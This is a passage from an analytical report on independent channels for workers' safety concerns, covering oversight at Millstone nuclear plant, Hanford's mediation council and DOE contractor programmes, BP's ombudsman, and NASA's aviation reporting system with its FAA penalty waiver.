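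The order gave the company 60 days to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan, and the main terms of that oversight were as follows:

- The company would propose the organisation, but the NRC had to approve it, along with its plan of work.
- None of its members could have had any direct involvement in the activities they were to oversee.
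- Its staff would have "unfettered site access" once they had cleared the NRC's security requirements.
- It would audit the company's handling of concerns and, where necessary, investigate cases of alleged harassment itself.
- It would send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every three months, and the company had to answer each recommendation.
- The oversight would continue until the company had corrected the original problems to the NRC's satisfaction.

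Simultaneous reporting mattered because it left the company no opportunity to soften a finding before the regulator saw it.

Unlike QTC, which had conducted the interviews at Watts Bar, the outside organisation at Millstone was there chiefly to watch how the company treated people. The NRC did not intend it as a new place to take complaints. If a worker brought it a safety concern, it first had to encourage him to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. Only if he refused both would it accept the concern and forward it to the NRC. It had to limit who learned his name, but it could not withhold the name from the NRC.

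### Little Harbor Consultants

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants in December 1996. The NRC examined the team members' résumés and interviewed each of them at length by telephone. It also required both companies to swear that neither Little Harbor nor its staff had a financial stake in Northeast Utilities. Joseph Callan, the NRC's senior staff official, describes the process in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998). The team leader had chaired a review of the troubled Comanche Peak plant in Texas. Another member had co-ordinated an employee concerns programme at a different nuclear project, and a third was a lawyer who specialised in wrongful dismissal.

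Little Harbor won conditional approval in April 1997 and formal approval in August, ten months after the order. Northeast Utilities was paying the firm, so the contract also barred it from working at any of the utility's plants for 12 months after the order ended. This was meant to remove the temptation to write favorable reports in the hope of more business.

Little Harbor listed 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and judged Millstone against them through interviews, case files and observation of daily work. The company had written four criteria for restarting a reactor: employees were willing to raise concerns, managers resolved them effectively, the employee concerns programme worked for people dissatisfied with their managers' response, and managers noticed and dealt with troubled departments. Little Harbor matched its attributes to these criteria and graded both on a scale from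 red (significant weakness) through yellow (middling) to green (world class). Any grade below yellow was unacceptable for restart.

It could not give the company orders, but it presented its assessments at nine public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and April 1998. NEAC, Connecticut's nuclear advisory council, sent observers. The company wanted to restart its reactors, so it could not easily ignore criticism made in front of its regulator and local residents.

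In July 1997 Little Harbor reported that staff in the employee concerns programme were not following their own manual and were closing some cases improperly, and that some employees had lost confidence in the programme. By December it judged that the programme was working effectively. By April 1998 it had made about 111 recommendations. It considered the company's responses to 43 of them fully acceptable, and its responses to another 24 acceptable but in need of continued monitoring. Another 40 responses still needed evaluation, and the company had not yet answered the other four recommendations.

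The NRC also checked Little Harbor's work and found parts of it inadequate. Little Harbor's first quarterly report did little more than refer readers to slides from the public meetings, though the second was much more complete. Until early 1998, Little Harbor also had no formal system for tracking whether the company had acted on its recommendations. NRC staff reviewed 18 of the company's case files themselves and reached conclusions similar to Little Harbor's.

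### The valve contractors

The most serious test came in the summer of 1997, soon after Little Harbor started work. The company disciplined two contractors in the department that maintained motor-operated valves, in what looked like retaliation for raising concerns. In the same period it disciplined present and former training staff, which also led to claims of discrimination. The outsider's presence had evidently not stopped managers from behaving as before.

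Little Harbor investigated both incidents and issued formal reports. The company accepted that it had treated the valve contractors wrongly, reversed its actions and took remedial steps. It then set up an Executive Review Board, which had to examine any proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or dismissal before it took effect. The board mainly considered whether the action might be retaliation or might frighten other workers. Its four voting members were all company managers, but the chairman of a panel of employees also attended. The same review covered contractors' staff, whose own employers had previously handled most of their discipline.

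This review happens before the employer acts, when a worker cannot yet file a retaliation complaint. It was also much quicker than formal enforcement. The contractors had their remedy within months, but by January 1999 the NRC had still not announced what action it would take over the case.

### What the numbers show

The table gives Callan's figures for Millstone. Focus areas are departments where the company had found problems between managers and staff.

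| Measure | 1996 | 1997 | Early 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 in January and February |
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 | 47 in January and February |
| Company concerns found to be substantiated | 53 | 109 | Not given |
| Full-time staff in the employee concerns programme | 3 or 4 before the order | Not given | About 25 in April |
| Employees' average rating of their leaders, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November | 5.70 in June, 5.80 in November | Not given |
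| Focus areas | Not given | 33 at mid-year | 9 in March |

Allegations to the NRC did not fall in 1997, and Millstone had more of them than any other nuclear site in the country. But concerns raised with the company more than doubled. The company received 2.7 concerns for every allegation that reached the NRC, up from about 1.4 in 1996. The share of concerns that were substantiated stayed at 55 per cent, so the extra concerns were no weaker than the earlier ones. These figures fit the view that workers had become more willing to try their employer first.

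Other explanations are possible. The company was reworking three reactors, which gives people more to report, and was urging them to report it. A programme with six times as many staff can also record more cases.

The fall in focus areas is weaker evidence than it looks, because during the period the company stopped counting departments where it had caught the trouble early and was already dealing with it. The NRC accepted the new practice but pointed out that the count might no longer be a useful measure.

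Little Harbor interviewed 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, including workers from every department. It asked how willing they were to raise concerns and how confident they were that the company would handle them properly. These interviews are the best evidence of how opinion changed while Little Harbor was there, but they cannot show what workers thought before it arrived. By spring 1998, 88 per cent of the people it contacted who had used the employee concerns programme said they would do so again. That is a good result, but it leaves out anyone who was too frightened to use the programme.

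### Restart and the end of the order

In April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company's performance acceptable for restart on all four criteria. The employee panel, whose approval the company also required, agreed. In June the commissioners authorised the third reactor to restart, but they kept Little Harbor in place. The reactor restarted in July.

By November the firm was ready to support an NRC decision to end its role. In January 1999 the NRC's staff recommended closing the order. Travers (1999) argued in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that the company had kept up its performance for seven months with little help from Little Harbor, that allegations to the NRC had dropped substantially, and that surveys indicated the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns. He also warned that there was "still some fragility" in the programmes,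 particularly with a management reorganisation coming. The NRC did not expect to announce its enforcement decision in the valve case, Millstone's worst recent episode, until after the commissioners had dealt with the order, so they had to judge the plant's recovery before that case had formally concluded.

In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, Diaz (1999) agreed with the NRC staff, and the commissioners lifted the order. NRC staff explained at a later public meeting that the company then kept Little Harbor on for periodic audits. The agency also continued its own inspections.

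To keep Little Harbor, the company had to remove the 12-month ban on future work from the contract. The NRC's staff did not object. They thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical throughout, and several local residents had asked for it to stay. There is no sign that the prospect of more work had influenced its reports. But a ban that the parties can drop as soon as the job is done is a weak safeguard, because a consultant may expect them to drop it.

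### How the two arrangements compare

| | Watts Bar | Millstone |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the outsider | TVA | The company proposed it and the NRC approved it |
| Who could end its work | TVA | The NRC |
| Who could see workers' names | QTC, and later the NRC | Little Harbor and the NRC |
| What depended on its verdict | TVA's own staff decided whether to accept the findings of investigations | The NRC relied heavily on its verdict when deciding whether a reactor could restart |

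The last row probably explains most of the difference in influence. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), lost revenue from the idle reactors and the cost of repairs nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities, and the NRC fined it $2.1 million, then a record. The fine was small compared with the cost of another month's shutdown. Little Harbor had no formal power over the company, but an unfavourable grade from it could prolong the shutdown, which would be extremely expensive.

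Such pressure can also corrupt the evidence. A company in that position has a strong incentive to make its surveys look good, and its employees may want the plant to reopen as much as its managers do. It was therefore important that Little Harbor conducted its own interviews and that the NRC checked case files itself.

The arrangement would be hard to copy where a regulator has no power to keep a plant shut. A company that hires its own outsider could promise to publish the outsider's reports and not to dismiss them early, but it would not lose its licence to operate if it broke those promises.

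### What else changed at Millstone

Little Harbor's work was one of several changes at Millstone. In September 1996, a month before the order, Northeast Utilities hired Bruce Kenyon to run its nuclear plants. He insisted on full authority, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review, the board created a new chief executive's post for him. Volunteers from the workforce, including union members and contractors, designed the new employee concerns programme. The company retrained its supervisors and had staff rate them, and supervisors who scored below 4 had to work on improving. The NRC had also created a special office to oversee the plant.

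The timing of the leadership ratings suggests that some of these changes mattered more than Little Harbor did, at least at first. The average rating rose by almost a full point between November 1996 and June 1997. Little Harbor did not receive conditional approval until April 1997 and began its first interviews in June, so it cannot have contributed much to that gain. Over the next five months, with the firm fully at work, the average rose by another tenth of a point. The ratings came from the company's own survey and covered leadership in general, so they do not show whether people felt safe to speak, but they do suggest that opinion of managers improved soon after the new chief executive arrived.

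John Carroll, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Sachi Hatakenaka, then a doctoral candidate there, studied Millstone for several years. In *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, they attribute the recovery to the NRC's order, the mandated oversight and, "above all", leaders at every level who were open to learning. They also found that mistrust and hurt lingered and could resurface in new situations. Their article is for managers, so it may give leadership more of the credit. One plant's experience is not enough to separate the effects of the order from those of the new leaders.

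The company had already received reports with much the same findings for five years, which counts against the explanation that it simply needed better information about its problems. Before 1996, no regulator would keep the reactors idle until the company acted on those findings. Little Harbor's most distinctive contribution was probably to give the regulator a detailed account of daily life at the plant, which occasional inspections had failed to provide.

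### After the outsiders leave

Millstone now belongs to Dominion Energy. In 2021 Dominion's chief nuclear officer, Dan Stoddard, described the plant's reporting channels to a local newspaper, The Day, for *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). Workers can report a problem with equipment or procedures through the company's corrective action system, use the employee concerns programme, or go directly to the NRC. Stoddard said that every nuclear plant has an employee concerns programme and that Millstone's employees do not fear coming forward. That is management's opinion, and managers at Millstone have been badly wrong before about whether employees feared raising concerns.

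Duke Energy's workers have much the same choice, plus the vendor-hosted hotline, which still leaves the investigating to Duke.

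## Hanford's mediation council and BP's outside ombudsman

At Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in southeast Washington State, contractors agreed to investigate safety disputes jointly with some of their critics. Company managers, whistleblower advocates and neutral outsiders sat on one panel, and the company promised in advance to follow any recommendation the whole panel agreed on. BP set up a simpler arrangement in 2006, appointing a retired judge as ombudsman for its American operations.

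### Where the council came from

Hanford produced nuclear material for weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War. By the early 1990s the work there had shifted to cleaning up heavy contamination near the Columbia River. The Energy Department is responsible for the site, but private contractors do the work. Several workers who raised safety concerns had ended up in long, public lawsuits with those contractors.

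In 1992 Christine Gregoire, then head of the state's ecology department, asked the University of Washington to study how Hanford handled such cases, and the researchers recommended a new way to settle them. Two years later, according to Government Executive's *Healing Hanford* (1999), Westinghouse Hanford, then the main contractor, signed an agreement with public interest groups to set up an independent body. The Energy Department approved the new body, called the Hanford Joint Council, and gave it a grant intended to keep it independent. The council had started work by the end of 1995.

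Jonathan Brock, a professor at the university, had worked on the study and became the council's first chairman. In *Full and Fair Resolution of Whistleblower Issues*, Brock (1999) argued that the law had strengthened people's right to raise safety issues without providing the tools to resolve them. A worker can win back wages in a retaliation case without anyone inspecting the tank he complained about. The council was supposed to address both the retaliation and the safety concern.

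The first version of Hanford's mediation council had three senior managers from contractors, one former whistleblower and two neutral members experienced in resolving conflicts. It closed in 2003, and the Hanford Concerns Council later replaced it, with a larger and more balanced membership. Brock (2013), in *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems*, describes a typical panel of three people from the company involved, three from employee advocacy organisations, three neutral members with no ties to Hanford companies, and a neutral chair.

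Members could not sit on a case if they had been directly involved in the dispute or would represent either side if it went to court. The company's seats went to senior officers. Supervisors, lawyers and personnel staff could give evidence but did not help write the recommendation.

### How a case went through

Suppose a worker at Hanford's tank farms, which store the site's liquid nuclear waste, believes vapours are making his crew ill. He has complained, and his supervisor is now preparing a poor appraisal of him.

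The council first decided whether the case fell within its scope and whether it could help, without judging who was right. Its charter limited it to workplace and environmental safety and health. It could not take disputes about money or classified information, or decide claims for health benefits. It also wanted only difficult cases that the company's own procedures, a regulator or a court seemed unlikely to resolve.

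If the council took the case, the worker and the company signed an agreement to co-operate and keep the matter confidential, and agreed to put any other proceedings on hold. If the worker had already complained to OSHA, for example, he and the company would ask the agency to suspend the case. He kept his legal rights and could leave the council's process at any time.

However, he could not start new legal action while the council was working on his case. That might matter to someone who had not yet gone to OSHA, because months of discussion could use up much of the 180 days allowed for filing a complaint.

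A small team with at least one member from each side, plus a neutral member, then interviewed the worker, managers and witnesses and read the documents. If the team needed an expert on vapours, all three groups of council members had to agree on the choice, so neither side could dismiss the expert as the other's hired witness. The team reported back to the full council, which looked for an explanation of the dispute and a solution that every member could accept.

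This requirement for consensus gave every member a veto, so advocates could block a recommendation that sacrificed the worker's interests and managers could block one the company would find intolerable. It also allowed the company to make an unusually strong promise that its president would carry out any recommendation the council agreed on, except in rare circumstances. The worker remained free to refuse the council's recommendation.

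The company kept some control over its decisions, because its own senior officers had to agree to a recommendation first. The recommendation then went straight to the president, so the company's lawyers and middle managers could not quietly shelve it. The president could change a policy or move a supervisor without asking the people the worker had complained about.

A recommendation could cover more than the worker's job. For the tank-farm worker, it might include new air monitoring, a revised procedure and a different supervisor. Brock reports that the company often assigned someone to act as a buffer between a worker and his managers for a short time after he returned to normal duties.

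### Protecting the worker during the case

The council could step in before an employer punished a worker, somewhat as the review board at Millstone did, and called this "stabilization". It could have the worker's appraisal postponed, delay a pending dismissal, or arrange a temporary move to another work area. The company normally had to suspend its own investigation, and managers who needed to speak to the worker about the case did so under rules worked out with the council.

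A council member from the advocacy side usually kept in touch with the worker, often every week. This kept him informed and gave the council early warning if his supervisor was making trouble. Workers were free to hire a lawyer, but according to Brock, few felt they needed one.

These measures helped only if the company respected them, and sometimes it did not. A University of Washington summary of the first council's closing report describes cases in which middle managers breached an employee's confidentiality and legal reviews caused needless delay. The report also found that top executives often responded better to safety concerns than some of the managers below them, which supports the decision to send recommendations directly to the president. But six chief executives came and went during the council's life, and each departure set back its work.

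No case became a news story once the council had accepted it, which Brock considers an advantage because managers were more willing to admit mistakes in private. But confidentiality also meant, as with the NRC's mediation, that colleagues might never learn that a worker had complained and kept his job. Knowing this could have encouraged them to speak up. The council did have to report any breach of law or regulation it found, so the company could not use the process to hide one.

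### Caseload and results

Three accounts, all drawing on the council or its chairman, give similar results at different dates.

| Account | People or cases received | Cases formally accepted | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Executive, 1999 | Not given | About 24 | Recommendations in about three-quarters, all accepted, and the rest resolved without one |
| Closing report of the first council, 2003 | Nearly 100 | 40 | All resolved |
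| Brock, 2013 | About 140 | About half | All resolved |

If the later counts are comparable, the second council accepted about 30 cases in roughly its first eight years. Both councils handled a small number of disputes that had gone badly wrong, rather than collecting reports on a large scale.

The council's 100 per cent resolution rate is hard to compare with the NRC's mediation programme, where about half of cases have historically settled, because the council turned away about half of its potential cases. It counted a case as resolved when its members reached consensus and both the company and the worker accepted the result. This does not establish that the hazard was removed or that the worker kept his job, although Brock says most returned to productive work. In a few cases the conflict started again later, often after a change of management.

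The council looked for the most polarised disputes, so selection could also have made its job harder. But the evidence comes from its own records and from a chairman who had helped design it. Brock compares its cases favourably with those of workers whose employers did not take part, but he does not match similar cases and follow both groups over time. An outside researcher with access to the files might have found out how many workers were still employed at Hanford two years later and how many of the promised repairs had been made.

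The evidence on cost is somewhat better. The first council spent an average of $62,000 on each case, while according to its closing report, most federal whistleblower cases cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. The council's annual budget averaged $360,000, or about $2.9 million over eight years. That is $72,000 for each of its 40 cases, so the $62,000 figure seems to include most of its running costs.

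Even if the council's cases were easier than those that reached court, the council's could have cost several times as much and still compared well. The figures probably leave out the time company managers spent on cases and the cost of any repairs. Court cases also take up managers' time, though, and can leave the original hazard unfixed.

Few of the council's resolutions involved payments to workers. Brock has noticed that people often asked for large sums at first and lost interest in money as the council dealt with the safety problem and their careers. He takes this to mean that most had wanted the problem fixed. That is plausible, but company managers also had to agree to any payment, and a worker tired of the dispute might settle for less than a judge would award.

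### Beryllium, an explosion and tank vapours

The first council also took up hazards that affected many people. It pressed for measures to protect workers from beryllium, a toxic metal, and for independent medical tests after an explosion at Hanford in 1997. A court could not have ordered either in one person's employment case.

Its successor arranged an independent review, published in 2010, of chemical vapours at the tank farms. Brock says that Washington River Protection Solutions, the tank-farm contractor, adopted most of the recommendations and that this effectively ended years of conflict.

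At a March 2012 committee meeting of the Hanford Advisory Board, a public panel that advises on the cleanup, participants heard that workers avoided some areas because of the smell and that technicians' instruments could not detect every chemical (Hanford Advisory Board, 2012). The Energy Department had accepted an earlier panel's advice that a health technician be present whenever workers transferred waste, but the requirement had since disappeared, supposedly for lack of staff. The department had also embraced the council's report. The discussion is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vapour problem was largely over, though it does not prove that the council's recommendations failed.

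The same contractor fired Shelly Doss, an environmental specialist at the tank farms, in 2011 after she raised nuclear and environmental safety issues. According to The Daily Herald's *Hanford whistleblower settles with contractor*, federal labour officials issued a preliminary order for the company to rehire her and pay her more than $220,000. The two sides later settled on undisclosed terms. The council handled a few cases a year and could not protect everyone at a site this large.

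### How the first council ended

In March 2003 Fluor Hanford, one of the main contractors, told the council it would stop taking part and spend the money on its own safety efforts. The council closed that year because it had lost its corporate funding. Gregoire, by then the state's attorney general, said officials did not know how anyone would replace the council's vital functions.

By its own account, the council resolved every case it took, but it still collapsed after losing one important member. The Energy Department had approved the arrangement, but companies joined voluntarily, so a new contractor or chief executive could decide that the earlier commitment was no longer worthwhile.

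Company representatives, advocates and neutral members revised the charter in 2004 and 2005 with help from the department. Brock wrote in 2013 that the council system had operated for 16 of the previous 18 years. Workers had to use the ordinary channels during the apparent gap of about two years, and at any time if their employer had not joined.

### The contractors' own concerns programmes

Those ordinary channels included employee concerns programmes run by the contractors and by the Energy Department. The Hanford Site's website described the staff of these programmes as a "neutral third party", but GAO found good reasons to doubt this.

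GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) examined ten contractors at three of the department's sites, including Hanford. Some of the contractors' concerns programmes belonged to the personnel office or the general counsel's office, which typically also managed layoffs and defended the company against retaliation claims. Another programme reported to the vice president responsible for engineering and quality assurance, both areas that workers might want to raise concerns about. The contractor moved that programme twice during the audit, and it eventually reported to the chief executive, but the department's policy did not prevent the company from moving it back.

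One manager of a contractor's concerns programme had investigated an employee of an affiliated company on management's behalf. The employee had raised safety concerns about the plant being built at Hanford to treat the site's tank waste, and later claimed retaliation. The manager could not recall exactly why he had done the investigation. He and his company's lawyer told GAO that there was no conflict of interest because he and the employee worked for different companies.

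In another case, a concerns manager confirmed that a worker's managers had broken safety rules. She told GAO that her company's general counsel then pressed her to change the finding to "unsubstantiated". This is only her account, but it shows why it matters where such an office sits in the organisation. The general counsel, whose job was to defend the company, had a direct interest in her conclusion.

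A worker who distrusted his employer's programme could use the department's own, which was a third-party channel. Its staff could still send his concern to the contractor to investigate, without asking his permission or even telling him. Between fiscal 2009 and 2014, one of the department's sites transferred 14 per cent of the concerns it received and referred another 26 per cent, while another site rarely did this more than once a year.

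The department missed these problems in its oversight of the contractors' programmes. When it reviewed a programme, it checked whether the programme had enough resources, kept its files properly and ran a hotline, but did little or nothing to assess its independence.

### When contractors measured fear themselves

GAO found similar weaknesses in the surveys meant to show whether workers felt free to speak up. After a federal safety board criticised the safety culture at Hanford's waste treatment plant in 2011, the Department of Energy reviewed other nuclear sites, using both outside experts and self-assessments by local offices and contractors.

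The experts' surveys of four projects and a whole plant in Texas mostly had high response rates. At four of the five, only 60 to 70 per cent of contractor employees agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. The self-assessments were much less reliable. Some had leading questions, and one organisation thought a response rate of 25 per cent was good.

Workers also doubted that their answers would stay anonymous. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, only 18 of 97 employees completed one survey. Responses dropped within hours of its launch, after someone asked whether the electronic folder holding the answers would protect people's identities. At Hanford, organisers abandoned their first attempt at a 2012 survey when they found they could link participants to their responses. When they tried again, some managers reportedly pressed staff to give favourable answers. The consultant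 then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect anonymity.

Even when the survey figures were sound, the contractor and the department interpreted similar results differently. In surveys between 2012 and 2014, 63 to 74 per cent of staff at Hanford's waste treatment plant agreed that they could raise concerns at any level without fear, which the contractor took as good news. A separate survey for the department in 2014 asked different questions and got slightly higher figures, with 72 to 80 per cent agreeing that managers did not tolerate retaliation, but the department's reviewers marked the subject as needing attention.

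### Getting a remedy from the Energy Department

A contractor's employee could seek compensation through OSHA or through the Energy Department's 708 programme. GAO examined 87 of the programme's cases and found that workers were often at a disadvantage. In a random sample of 30 cases, 22 workers appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had prepared 26 of the companies' responses. The department generally reimbursed contractors' legal costs, at least provisionally, but could not do so after a final ruling against them.

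Workers had only 90 days to file. If they won, the department did not have to order any particular remedy, and they could not enforce any order it made. In 1998 a federal court dismissed a man's case seeking to make the department enforce a $300,000 award against a contractor. The judge called the rule behind the programme "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". The department revised the rule a year later without fixing this.

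A trial scheme introduced in 2013 gave workers three years to file a complaint and allowed them to enforce an order in court. But it applied only if the department had added it to the contract, and none of the five Hanford contractors GAO examined had adopted it.

The contractors also faced little risk of a penalty. The department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), the page that summarises the audit and tracks its recommendations. Officials gave GAO examples of how this could affect workers, including a subcontractor who lost the work after reporting safety concerns and an employee whose company had allegedly fired her for co-operating with GAO.

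Tom Carpenter of Hanford Challenge, a Seattle watchdog group, had already complained about the formal channels in Northwest News Network's *Hanford Whistleblowers Senate Hearing Forces Few Answers Into the Open* (2014). He accepted that the department and its contractors believed in workers' ability to come forward, but said they "just don't have any processes that work". Two Hanford whistleblowers had hoped to speak at the Senate hearing the article covered, but a senior Republican on the committee blocked their invitation. Carpenter was also dissatisfied with GAO's proposals. In a statement from Hanford Challenge (2016), he argued that the department would not reform itself and asked Congress for punitive damages and direct access to jury trials.

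Some reforms followed slowly. Since January 2017 the department has been able to fine contractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety. It issued new rules for concerns programmes in January 2019, but Senator Grassley (2024) complained in a letter to the energy secretary that three of GAO's six recommendations were still open, including the one on the programmes' independence.

GAO has since closed that recommendation. A checklist now requires the department's reviewers to confirm that a contractor's programme is separate from line management, personnel and legal staff, but the department does not dictate where contractors place the programme. GAO still considers its call for independent measurement of workers' willingness to speak up only partly addressed.

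### BP's ombudsman

BP's workers also distrusted its internal channels. In 2006 corroded pipelines leaked at its Prudhoe Bay oilfield in Alaska, where workers had complained about maintenance for years. That year BP's American business appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge who had earlier run enforcement at the US securities regulator, as its outside ombudsman. His deputy was Billie Garde, a lawyer experienced in whistleblower cases. She also knew the Hanford system, and Brock thanks her in his article for helping him recognise common patterns in these disputes.

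The office took concerns from BP's American employees and contractors. Unlike the informal ombudsmen described by the International Ombuds Association, it investigated complaints and reached conclusions, but it could not order BP to act on them.

Its best-known case concerned Atlantis, a BP platform in the Gulf of Mexico. Kenneth Abbott, a former contractor on the project, said that BP lacked final, approved engineering documents for much of the platform's undersea equipment. An operator might need those documents in an emergency. In 2010 Garde told him that the office had substantiated his concern that BP had not followed its own procedures. BP denied that the platform was unsafe.

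The federal offshore regulator later investigated and let Atlantis keep operating. Abbott also sued BP for defrauding the government, but a federal judge ruled against him in 2014 and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017. Garde could still have been right, because a company can break its own paperwork rules without defrauding anyone or creating an immediate danger. But the results show how little an ombudsman's finding can settle. Garde worked inside BP's ombudsman program and was willing to contradict the company, yet Abbott still needed a regulator to decide whether the platform was safe and a court to decide whether BP owed anything.

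Under a council like Hanford's, a dispute over missing drawings would have gone to a panel that included senior BP managers. They would have had to agree on the facts with the worker's advocates, and any joint recommendation would have bound the company's president. But the managers could have prevented a recommendation by refusing to agree. Sporkin's office could reach an unwelcome conclusion without BP's consent, which is an advantage when managers are determined to deny a problem.

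BP paid for the ombudsman's office and eventually closed it. More groups had a stake in the Hanford council's survival, including the state and the advocacy groups that had signed its founding agreement, but Fluor was still able to end it by leaving. Sharing control of the council gave advocates a say in individual cases but no power to keep a company from leaving. The Energy Department was better placed to do that because it awarded the contracts and could have made membership a condition of them.

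## Aviation: reports to NASA, joint review committees and the Boeing experience

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for American aviation. The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, most of them from pilots, who can describe their own mistakes without the regulator learning who they are. Unlike the Hanford council, which took on a few bitter disputes a year, ASRS does not settle disputes.

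### Why the regulator turned to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting, the United crew reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme and United warned its other pilots, but there was no way to pass the warning to pilots at TWA.

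The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own national reporting scheme in the spring of 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it also punishes pilots who break its rules. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that the FAA had also run an earlier study of near collisions, which was supposed to be co-operative, and that contributors believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Most aviation organisations opposed the new scheme.

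The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its Ames Research Center already employed scientists who studied human error in aviation. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to waive some penalties for people who used it. Organisations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend it to their members after winning small changes, including the removal of airlines' names from the database. They also got seats on a committee that advises NASA on how to run the system.

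The reporting system's founding documents name NASA as the recipient of reports, rather than "a third party". Linda Connell, a former director of the system, told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that this wording helped to build trust. It also makes it harder for the FAA to redirect the reports to a recipient it finds more convenient. At Watts Bar, by contrast, workers had confided in a contractor that TVA could dismiss.

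ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards.

### What happens to one report

Suppose an airline captain descends below her assigned altitude because a new chart is confusing. Nobody is hurt, and she isn't sure whether the controller noticed. She describes what happened in her own words on a form, which she submits through NASA's website or by mail.

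Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline while they work on the reports.

They check first for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover. NASA forwards these reports with the reporter's name. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The captain's report doesn't meet the legal definition of an accident, which covers events such as serious injury or substantial damage, so it stays with NASA.

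An analyst can telephone the person who filed the report to ask, for example, which line on the chart misled them or what the other pilot thought at the time. NASA was fairly selective about these calls in the early years. In 1979, it wanted to call back about 16 per cent of reporters, and it reached about 70 per cent of those it tried.

Next the analyst removes her name and any other detail that could identify her. NASA date-stamps the identification strip, the top part of the form with her name and address, and returns it to her as a receipt without keeping a copy. It later destroys the original report. Her report is confidential until then and anonymous afterwards, because NASA no longer has her name to disclose, even to a court.

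If the other pilot also reported the descent, the analysts combine the two accounts into one record. They code the reports they select for the public database, which airlines, researchers and journalists can search.

The captain also wants the chart corrected. NASA cannot order a correction, but it can send an alert, without her name, to whoever is responsible for the chart. In 2023 it told the FAA that two charts showed different versions of the same holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said it expected the charts to be corrected by October.

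Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, reports that NASA issued 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 responses. In a third of those responses, equivalent to about 14 per cent of all alerts, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert. Another 15 per cent of respondents had started work before the alert arrived, and 21 per cent disputed its facts. Connell counts 62 per cent of the responses as positive. That total includes recipients who agreed with the alert but saw no problem, or who could not fix it.

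Some organisations may have fixed the problem without replying, so 14 per cent is a minimum. Still, the captain cannot count on a fix, because NASA can do nothing more if the chart's owner ignores the alert.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But if the FAA learns of the captain's descent from a controller's radar, it can still investigate her and formally find that she broke the rules.

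The returned strip can then save her from the punishment. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she lacked the qualifications or competence for her work.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law or regulations during the previous five years.
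- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The finding stands, so if she makes another mistake in the next five years, she will not get a waiver. She can file as many reports as she likes. A pilot who deliberately flew too low would get no waiver, but the FAA still could not use his report to prove the violation.

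The waiver covers only what the FAA does. It contains no promise about what the captain's airline might do.

### The fight over immunity in 1979

The original waiver was far more generous. If anybody involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved. The agency had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and dropped the case if it did.

In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, who then ran the FAA, announced that he would abolish the waiver. Reporters would stay anonymous, but the agency would be free to punish violations it discovered by other means. Bond said that in 1976 and 1977 the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also claimed that the FAA already knew about most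 of the problems ASRS uncovered.

One of his critics, Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not, or could not, query NASA in time. ASRS managers, who were also critics, examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did not apply in 21 of those, which the FAA's staff had apparently not realised.

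The unions warned that people would stop reporting. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then let the FAA build a case on it. But Bond meant to keep the reports from the FAA. Burton had asked him whether suspicious pilots would understand this, and the association's president apparently did not.

They compromised later that year. Only the person who files a report can now benefit from it, she must prove that she filed on time, and the FAA can finish its investigation. In return, the ban on using the reports became a formal regulation, which is harder to change than an agreement between two agencies.

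People kept filing reports after the change. The designers of ASRS expected 2,000 reports a year. It was receiving more than 5,000 under the old terms and now receives around twenty times that number. Air traffic has grown and filing has become much easier, so the comparison cannot show how many reports the narrower waiver deterred. It does suggest that people will report without blanket immunity, though nobody has tested whether they would report with no immunity at all.

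### What the report counts can show

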